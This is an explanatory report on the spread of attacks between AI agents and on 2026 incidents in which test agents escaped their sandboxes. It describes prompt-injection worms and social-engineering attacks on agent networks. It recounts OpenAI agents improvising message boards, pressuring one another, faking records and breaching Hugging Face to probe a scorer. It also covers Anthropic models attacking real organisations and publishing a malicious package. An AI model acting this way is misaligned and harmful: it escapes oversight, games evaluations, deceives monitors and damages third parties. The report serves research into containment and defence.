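By late 2026, the infrastructure for agents to trade was more developed than the means of isolating their markets. The September paper already cited standard ways for agents to exchange messages and use tools. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decentralised infrastructure for agents, cites a draft Google standard for payments by agents and studies of ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for identifying them. DeepMind's market needs such standards, but they also make it easier for agents to trade in the ordinary economy, which increases permeability unless there are gateways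 and someone to operate them.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend pilot programmes under regulators' supervision, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy use or share out water in a farming district. These pilots are the smallest part of the proposal and may be the most practical. A university already controls its own network and can keep outside agents off it. Before letting the agents switch anything on, it could also count how many decisions its staff would have to approve each day.

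## Experiments on messages that spread from agent to agent

Neither Ngo nor Tomašev and colleagues tested whether barriers between agents stop anything from spreading. Several research groups came closer in 2026 by releasing harmful messages into networks of agents, mostly simulated, and counting how many agents passed them on. Their results can be used to estimate how reliable a gate between agents would have to be.

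### One message on Microsoft's internal platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live platform inside the company. More than 100 agents used the platform, each acting for a person. They ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, and the agent could then post in a forum, message other agents, schedule meetings, trade goods or send money. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of conversation history and had built reputations with one another.

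The platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited how often they could use their tools, and took some tools away from agents that other agents voted down. But any agent could look up another in a directory and message it directly without human approval.

In one test, the researchers sent one of six agents a message containing a request for private data from its owner's wallet and an instruction to pass the request on. All six agents complied. The message returned to the first agent after six hops and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense. It stopped only when the agents ran out of permitted actions. Each agent had forwarded the message to only one other, so the number of copies in circulation did not grow.

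Harm also spread without agents copying the original message. In another test, the researchers asked one agent to find out about a second agent's set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire and, over five messages, obtained the medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation of the second agent's owner. A filter for copies of the researchers' message would have found nothing after the first hop. In a third test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence.

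A few agents showed early signs of resistance by warning others about suspicious content without being told to. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research gives no figures for the effect, so it is unclear how much protection this offered. The manifesto also spread through the same forum as the false accusation, so a partition that stopped the accusation would have stopped the manifesto too, unless the operator had a separate way to send out warnings.

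### AgentWorm and a sandbox that nobody had switched on

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run their own agents. OpenClaw had over 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated test network. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful instructions stayed in the agent's settings, took effect after a restart and appeared in the agent's later messages.

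The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, with rates ranging from 40% against the most resistant model to 84% against the least resistant. Against the most resistant model, the success rate rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% within three attempts.

The researchers started 90 chains of infection and followed each for up to five hops. Chains averaged between 3.0 and 4.8 hops, depending on the route the instructions took. They were shortest when agents had to reproduce the message themselves, because successive rewrites made it vaguer and less authoritative. Many of the other chains reached the five-hop limit, so the experiment doesn't show how far they would have gone.

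Zhang and colleagues then tried three kinds of defence on four of the models. Warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the attacker's success from 65% to 37% at best. But Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that a brief warning made agents almost immune to ideas that other agents tried to talk them into. Warnings may have worked less well in the OpenClaw tests because models sometimes read them in the same settings file as the harmful instructions and gave both equal weight.

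The second defence restricted which commands an agent could run. This stopped the harmful commands completely, but the instructions still entered the settings in 75% of trials and the agent passed them on in 70%. An operator who looked only for damage would have missed the spread.

OpenClaw's existing sandbox reduced all three figures to zero. It runs an agent's tools in a disposable container, so any change the agent makes to its settings disappears when the session ends. This result is more trustworthy than the results for warnings because it depends on the sandbox's design rather than the model's judgment. But it applies only to attacks that need to alter the settings. Microsoft's circulating message only needed agents to forward it while they were active, so this sandbox would probably not have stopped it. The tests did not measure how well sandboxed agents did their ordinary work.

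Hardly anyone seems to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none enabled it. Of the 36 that were backups of installations people had run, 29 required a login. A login controls who can reach the agent, but it doesn't stop harmful messages that come through a channel the agent already trusts. People who publish their configuration files may not be typical, and even among similar users, finding no sandbox in 36 installations is consistent with nearly 10% using one. Still, the result suggests that most people won't turn on a safeguard that is off by default.

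### The reproduction number and a gate on every link

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, a message that infects each agent it reaches with probability *p* tends to spread through a large network if each infected agent contacts more than 1/*p* others. At a success rate of 63%, the threshold is about 1.6 contacts per agent.

Zhang and colleagues include clean-up in their model of 40,000 agents. In each cycle, every infected agent contacts five others, and each contact with a clean agent infects it at the rate measured in the trials. Operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and cleaned agents can be infected again. The share of agents infected settles at 95% to 97%, or at 37% to 58% if operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle. The number of contacts and both clean-up rates are assumptions.

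The paper puts the reproduction number, R, at 21 to 32. If a gate on every link catches a share *c* of harmful messages, each infected agent infects R(1 − *c*) others. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1, so *c* must exceed 1 − 1/R. The gate therefore has to catch more than 95% of harmful messages if R is 21, and more than about 97% if R is 32.

The paper's R is a ratio of two continuous rates rather than a count of infections. The rates are ln(1 + *ks*) for infection and −ln(1 − *g*) for clean-up, where *k* is the number of contacts per cycle, *s* the success rate and *g* the share cleaned per cycle. For the most resistant model, R is ln 3 divided by −ln 0.95, or 21. The logarithm makes R smaller than the number of infections a gate has to deal with. An infected agent running that model infects 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per cycle at first, and with 5% cleaned per cycle it stays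 infected for 20 cycles on average, which gives 40 infections. The same calculation gives 84 for the least resistant model.

With these counts, the gate must catch between 97.5% and 98.8% of harmful messages. Including the gate in the paper's own formula as a reduction in the success rate gives almost the same result. The correction roughly halves the share of harmful messages that the gate can miss, from between one in 21 and one in 32 to between one in 40 and one in 84.

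R is much lower when contacts are measured rather than assumed. *AgentWorm* assumes that every infected agent meets five others in every cycle, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated offices and households in which assistants could not contact one another and harmful instructions travelled in files that users shared. In runs with 30 assistants, each assistant infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. In smaller runs, an assistant that opened an infected file usually took up the harmful goal (69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model), but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants opened were infected. Low exposure therefore limited the spread more than resistance did, which is encouraging for partitions because they work by reducing exposure.

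| Basis for R | R | Share a gate must catch |
|---|---|---|
| File sharing in simulated workflows, measured | 1.3–2.1 | 23–52% |
| Epidemic model, infections counted, 50% cleaned per cycle | 4–8.4 | 75–88% |
| Epidemic model, published ratio of rates, 5% cleaned per cycle | 21–32 | 95–97% |
| Epidemic model, infections counted, 5% cleaned per cycle | 40–84 | 97.5–98.8% |

The required catch rate varies so widely that any single figure reflects the assumed network more than agents in general. Fast clean-up can also substitute for accuracy, since a gate can miss ten times as many messages if half the infected agents are cleaned per cycle instead of 5%.

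Infected agents also differ widely in how many others they infect, which an average R does not show. In the larger file-sharing runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. An operator who cannot put a gate on every link could start with the agents and files that have the most readers.

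Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, describe how a gate on every link might work. A separate program beside each agent intercepts every message and outside request, then allows it, removes sensitive parts, refuses it or asks the user to approve it. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and a slower check of the context handles the rest. The rules come from a part of the system that the agents cannot reach, so an infected agent can't change them. The paper proposes this design but reports no measured catch rates.

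### A gate on the boundary

Partitioning a network lets its operator concentrate on fewer links. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested something similar with teams of six coding agents. When the first infected agent could message everyone, many of its ideas spread widely. When it could message only one agent, which linked it to the rest, few other agents adopted them. But the researchers had developed the messages carrying these ideas in fully connected teams, so messages developed for a divided team might spread further.

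Suppose an infected group of agents sends 20 harmful messages across its boundary, and each one that arrives has a 63% chance of causing an infection. Without a gate, the messages cause 12.6 new infections on average. A gate that catches 90% of them lets two through, which cause an average of 1.26 infections. If each of these infects a new group that behaves the same way, the outbreak grows. A gate that catches 95% lets one message through, which causes an average of 0.63 infections, so the outbreak tends to die out.

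The break-even catch rate is about 92% if the group sends 20 messages and 98.4% if it sends 100. With 15 or fewer, the 90% gate would be enough. Reducing permeability can therefore help as much as improving the reviewer, and it is often easier. Even with the 95% gate, there is still a 47% chance in this example that at least one infection gets out.

### Copies that pass the same reviewer

All these calculations depend on each message being approved or rejected independently. But the 20 messages may be copies of one message, and a reviewer who accepts the first copy will probably accept the others.

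In the extreme case, a gate catches 95% of distinct messages but treats all copies of a message alike. Then 19 out of 20 harmful messages never get out, but the twentieth always does and causes 12.6 infections per group, as it would without a gate. The average is still 0.63, but it no longer shows whether an outbreak will die out. If the next group relies on the same reviewer or AI filter, the message passes there too and keeps spreading.

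Repetition can also help the reviewer. A person who sees the same odd request for the fifth time may become suspicious, block the rest and look for the earlier ones. This works only if the copies reach the same person or if software counts them. The repetition is also harder to notice when agents reword the message.

A second reviewer adds less protection if it tends to miss the same messages as the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful messages independently, 1% get past both, but if the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% do. AI reviewers in particular may miss the same messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

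Accounts that seem independent can also be working together. In another of Microsoft's tests, the researchers used three accounts to contact each agent about the same invented audit and vouch for one another. Many agents accepted this as confirmation and disclosed private information. Some refused, including one that said agreement among several accounts didn't prove their authority.

### The controls in the Australian report

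*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, calls this kind of spread "cascading infection". Its controls depend on who can apply them. An organisation can limit its own agents' permissions and have their messages paraphrased. The operator of an environment shared by several organisations' agents can also confine those agents to monitored channels and trace where data came from. The report does not test these controls, but the experiments in this section provide some evidence about each.

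Monitored channels would have helped on Microsoft's platform, where no single agent could see that a message was circulating in a loop. But monitoring has to cover more than messages. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had private memories and no direct links, yet the infection reached most of them because people shared files. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Resetting an infected assistant's memory did not end an outbreak, since the next infected file could reinfect it.

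In paraphrasing, a program between two agents rewrites what one sends to the other. The shorter chains in *AgentWorm* suggest that rewording weakens harmful instructions. When agents had to reproduce the message themselves, 74% of hops succeeded, compared with 86% and 96% for the other routes. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that although retelling in long chains of agents often left little of the original idea, what remained could go on spreading just as well. Paraphrasing also damages legitimate messages. In Hammond and colleagues' study, repeatedly rewritten news articles lost many of their facts. Paraphrasing therefore seems better suited to casual text than to code or exact instructions.

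Tracing labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps that label through every later step. Software outside the agents has to do this because, as Microsoft's questionnaire test shows, a request can lose any sign of its origin when agents pass it on. After the first hop in that test, the request was in another agent's words and nothing in it pointed to the attacker. With reliable labels, a gate could flag anything derived from a stranger's message as suspect, even if an agent had reworded it. After an incident, an operator could use the labels to find every file and memory derived from the infected one.

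Limited permissions mainly reduce the damage, so the report classes them as a means of recovery. The command restrictions in *AgentWorm* had the same effect. They stopped the harmful commands, but the instructions kept spreading. An agent without access to its owner's wallet could still have forwarded Microsoft's message, but it would have had no wallet data to send.

### From test networks to deployed ones

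Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly than those in their experiments. In a busy channel, other messages compete for an agent's attention, and people may notice a strange request and step in. Some operators change the default settings, and some platforms shorten or filter messages. Test networks also tend to run a single model, so a message that works on one agent works on all of them.

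Laboratory tests can also understate the risk, because they use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can keep trying. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 development runs to find a message that spread reliably among assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna. That message reached 60% to 80% of the assistants in the larger simulations. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that newer models were mostly less susceptible, but the Luna result suggests that a better model may make an attack harder without ruling it out.

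Evidence from outside the laboratory consists mostly of attempts and accidents. The Australian report cites researchers who counted 506 prompt injections on Moltbook within 72 hours, but the count does not show how often they succeeded. The report also describes an accident in AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a workspace. In 2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

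According to the Australian report, tests of agent networks miss much of what happens in use. Agents and the links between them change after deployment, agents adapt to one another, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Because large tests are expensive, researchers simplify them. Microsoft's platform was the most realistic of these networks, but the message that circulated on it involved only six agents.

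None of these experiments had a person review messages before they spread, so none measured *c* for human reviewers. The Australian report suggests estimating it by slipping known bad items into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. This would give a catch rate for the kinds of message the testers had thought of, but the rate for a message designed to get past the reviewers could be much lower.

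## OpenAI's test models and the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, but hundreds of them found a way to communicate and carried out the attack together. The agents started by themselves, whereas researchers released the first harmful message in the experiments on Microsoft's platform and OpenClaw. OpenAI did not learn what the agents had done until a week after the attack ended. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026.

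### The test and the isolation around it

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs such tests before a release to decide which safeguards a model needs. It ran this one without the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to find the limits of the models' abilities.

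About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so each sandbox could contact an internal OpenAI service that downloaded software packages from the internet and kept copies. OpenAI also intended the agents to work without contact with one another. The technical report describes no step requiring human approval. Staff would learn of a problem only if a monitoring system raised an alert or someone noticed it by chance.

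The models circumvented this isolation through weaknesses in the infrastructure that the sandboxes shared.

### The attack and the search for its source

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories along with some internal data and credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also used accounts on four other services, two of which were involved in the attack.

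Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using AI models that sort its security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety rules blocked the work because they did not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used a model with downloadable weights, run on their own computers, to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions within hours. They found no evidence of tampering with Hugging Face's public models and datasets.

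When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

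Attributing the attack therefore took 12 days from the agents' first internet access in July and four days from Hugging Face's announcement. It also depended partly on luck, because the alert on 19 July came from activity unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn of its agents' role, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

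### What shared services do to a boundary

OpenAI's partition had to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. The package service weakened both barriers, in different ways.

The service needed its own internet connection to download packages. An agent that could make the service send other requests would therefore have internet access too, regardless of what its own sandbox blocked. Even an allowlist with a single entry permits everything that the listed destination can be made to do. Containment therefore depended on the boundary around the service, which OpenAI had designed to supply software reliably as well as to contain agents.

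The barrier between agents failed more easily. Even a perfect block on internet traffic would not have stopped agents from communicating, because their messages could stay inside the company's network, where the service could store what one agent wrote and show it to another. In May, agents built their first message board on the service using login details that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. According to the technical report, they did not need to exploit any vulnerability.

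A shared service also connects agents much faster than direct links would. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board in July. Connecting every pair directly would have taken 719,400 links, but one service they could all read and write to had the same effect. A diagram of the sandboxes would have shown no link between any two agents.

Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on this board between 8 and 13 July. Over 50 agents found it within a few hours of the first message. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only a few per cent took part, and about 700 of those joined the attack. A partition that holds for 95% of agents can still fail badly if the other 5% can find one another.

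Communication made the agents more capable. Some looked for weaknesses while others searched for credentials or assigned work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. This is evidence for Ngo's assumption that separated copies are less dangerous than a connected collective.

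The agents spread goals as well as information. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected it to help the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents.

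The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers as well as whether the answers were correct. OpenAI first reported that they were mainly after the answers, but within hours of setting up the board they could already produce a correct answer to any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

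### Warning signs from May onwards

An agent in a training run left the first note on the package service on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on that decision.

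The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. Investigators discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared login details, and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

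OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Evidently, neither the team that saw it in May nor the responders who saw it in June got that information to them. The leaders repaired a faulty service, but the more serious problem was a large group of agents that would look for another fault.

The technical report gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. One likely difficulty is that a hacking test is supposed to produce attacks on software, so an alert about one is easy to dismiss as normal. Staff would have needed to know the test's exact intended limits to see that the agents had gone beyond them.

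### What training may have reinforced

After the incident, OpenAI used AI models to search records of past training for similar behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

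Training rewarded agents for succeeding, sometimes regardless of how they did it. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI thinks such rewards reinforced the behaviour. It also suspects that the improvised message boards grew out of legitimate training in which agents learned to work together through an official tool.

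If OpenAI is right, a leak in a training sandbox does lasting damage. The research model trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Erasing the board in July removed the messages but not what the model had learned about looking for such openings. The evidence comes from trends in past records, and OpenAI did not train a second model in a properly sealed environment for comparison.

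The test made things worse, because some of its tasks may be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also joined the board more often when they had more time to reason. A persistent agent with an impossible task and a large budget has little left to try except getting out of its sandbox.

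### The repairs and what they cost

OpenAI's repairs correspond fairly closely to what went wrong.

| Failure | Repair |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared service | High-risk work may not reach the internet even indirectly, and agents cannot change their own network limits |
| One compromised service opened the way to other systems | Virtual machines confine untrusted code, with separate network limits around each sandbox and around the whole cluster |
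| Nobody noticed the attack while it was happening | AI monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff, at any hour for the most severe cases |
| Staff saw warning signs but let the tests continue | Written rules will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who decides to stop a test |
| Training rewarded cheating | Training will penalise unsafe behaviour at more stages and teach agents to be wary of unverified messages |

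The layered confinement matters most if an attacker can find new flaws, as these agents did. On 19 July the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A monitor that depends on the systems it watches could fail along with them, so the technical report calls for controls that are independent of one another.

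Preventing agents from communicating is harder than keeping them off the internet. OpenAI removed the package service from the environment, but agents will still need software, and any replacement that stores data for many users could become another message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had exchanged information in several other places, including outside websites, and that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. The new rules at least count unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

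OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would not have been enough by itself, since the alert of 27 June also reached the right people, and the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. A more important change is that staff who receive a severe alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a circuit breaker that would end a test if nobody answers the alert.

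The monitors depend on accurate records, which the agents worked hard to falsify. According to the technical report, no attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had faked some record of their own actions. These fakes were small trials, and the preparations for them remained visible. The agents showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, which supports monitoring it, at least while that remains true.

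OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Babcock and colleagues had expected delays and expenses like these to deter developers from heavy containment.

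### How far the case applies to released products

The agents ran without several safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. An automatic reviewer that checks risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. OpenAI also never meant to release the model that carried out most of the attack.

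The incident is therefore weak evidence about how an ordinary customer's agent behaves, but much better evidence about laboratories, which have to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards off and so depend more heavily on isolation. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single agent that finds a way out can share it with the others.

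### Outside scrutiny and what remains undisclosed

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

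Their investigation covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess the earlier warnings, the effects of training, OpenAI's response or its repairs, so their report cannot confirm OpenAI's account of any of these. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They saw no sign that these agents lied, but they could not rule it out.

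Journalists complained that the facts emerged slowly. In late July, Forlini contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page technical account with OpenAI's short update and asked when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). The answer came in the August report. Forlini later called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and noted that the company had still not published the agents' exact prompt (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues describe some of the instructions, which told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This is why the agents put so much effort into deceiving the scorer.

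Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) wanted to know which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt. OpenAI's report offers general advice but sets no standard that an outsider could check. The company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals, and that review would be the natural place to explain why the test continued after 27 June.

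## Anthropic's test incidents and its decision to cut live internet access

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checked whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have had no connection. Several had, and had then broken into real organisations' systems. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had exploited flaws in their isolation, Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake.

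### Seven test runs with an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking ability. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from another machine on the network. Irregular, an outside company, built these exercises. Anthropic told the models in the prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew that the machines had live internet access. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the filters that released products have.

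Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have gained internet access. The review found three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified the three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

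The first search was incomplete because the AI agents Anthropic relied on missed a set of records, which staff came across in August. Anthropic's assessment of 9 September therefore added a fourth incident, which dated from January, so tests with an open connection had been running for about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then examined more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

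| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied a real company's data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
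| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's systems after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Events this rare are easy to miss. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. A random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs found in July, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

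### A package that other people's computers installed

In the clearest example of an output spreading, Mythos 5 tried to win the exercise by uploading a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry where most Python software is available. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it.

Anthropic identified one of the 15 systems as a scanner that a security company uses to check new packages for malware. Anthropic's account mentions automated scanners in the plural, so some of the other systems were probably scanners too. If so, the count of 15 overstates how many developers installed the package. Scanners also install packages without anyone deciding that they should, which helps explain how the package could spread to a new system every four minutes on average.

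Removing the package prevented further installations but could not undo the first ones. The security company's scanner had already leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter one of the company's databases. To prevent this, a person would have had to review the upload before it went out. That review would have delayed the test very little, since the runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Presumably nobody had required one because nobody thought an upload could leave the sandbox.

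### From operational error to biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access and asked them to attack something, so they arguably had good reason to treat any system they found as part of the exercise. If that were the whole explanation, fixing the network would remove most of the danger.

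By 9 September, Anthropic thought that the models had also behaved badly, showing "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on) and "recklessness" (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic regretted making strong claims in July about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written.

The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from some point in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the run, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely to recognise that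 a system was real, which suggests that the signs were clear enough and that the model discounted them while it had a task to finish.

Anthropic had noted in July that its newest model, the research model, was the only one to stop after realising that its target was real, which seemed hopeful. But when researchers reran that situation using the same method, the model usually continued the attack. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attacks.

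Some press coverage, such as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, attributed the incidents to the models believing false information about the environment. This explanation does not fit Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real company, and the experiments make it doubtful for Mythos 5.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The open connection made the attacks possible, and the models continued them because of their reasoning and recklessness. The problem with the models' behaviour remains when testers give them internet access on purpose. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had intentionally connected it to the internet.

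Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. It tested a broader suspicion, that flawed training tasks can lead to misbehavior, by training a model on 80 tasks that a model could pass, or had passed, by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before the extra training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. OpenAI suspected a similar link in its own case but lacked such a comparison. However, the experiment exaggerates the flaws in ordinary training, because all 80 tasks were flawed.

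People had been checking Anthropic's training tasks, but by spring the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month. It found problems in over 10% of them and reinstated those only after repairs. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

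An agent's explanation can also mislead an automated reviewer. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, those that read the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A person who approves actions based on an agent's account of them could presumably make the same mistake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

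In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a test that relies on the model to avoid harmful actions.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, the nonprofit that helped examine the OpenAI incident. METR can see records outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Outside investigators could check in particular whether the larger search, in which Claude reviewed Claude's records, missed anything.

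### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had run commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web tool. Anthropic judged these cases to be much less severe than the earlier break-ins and to have had minimal real-world impact.

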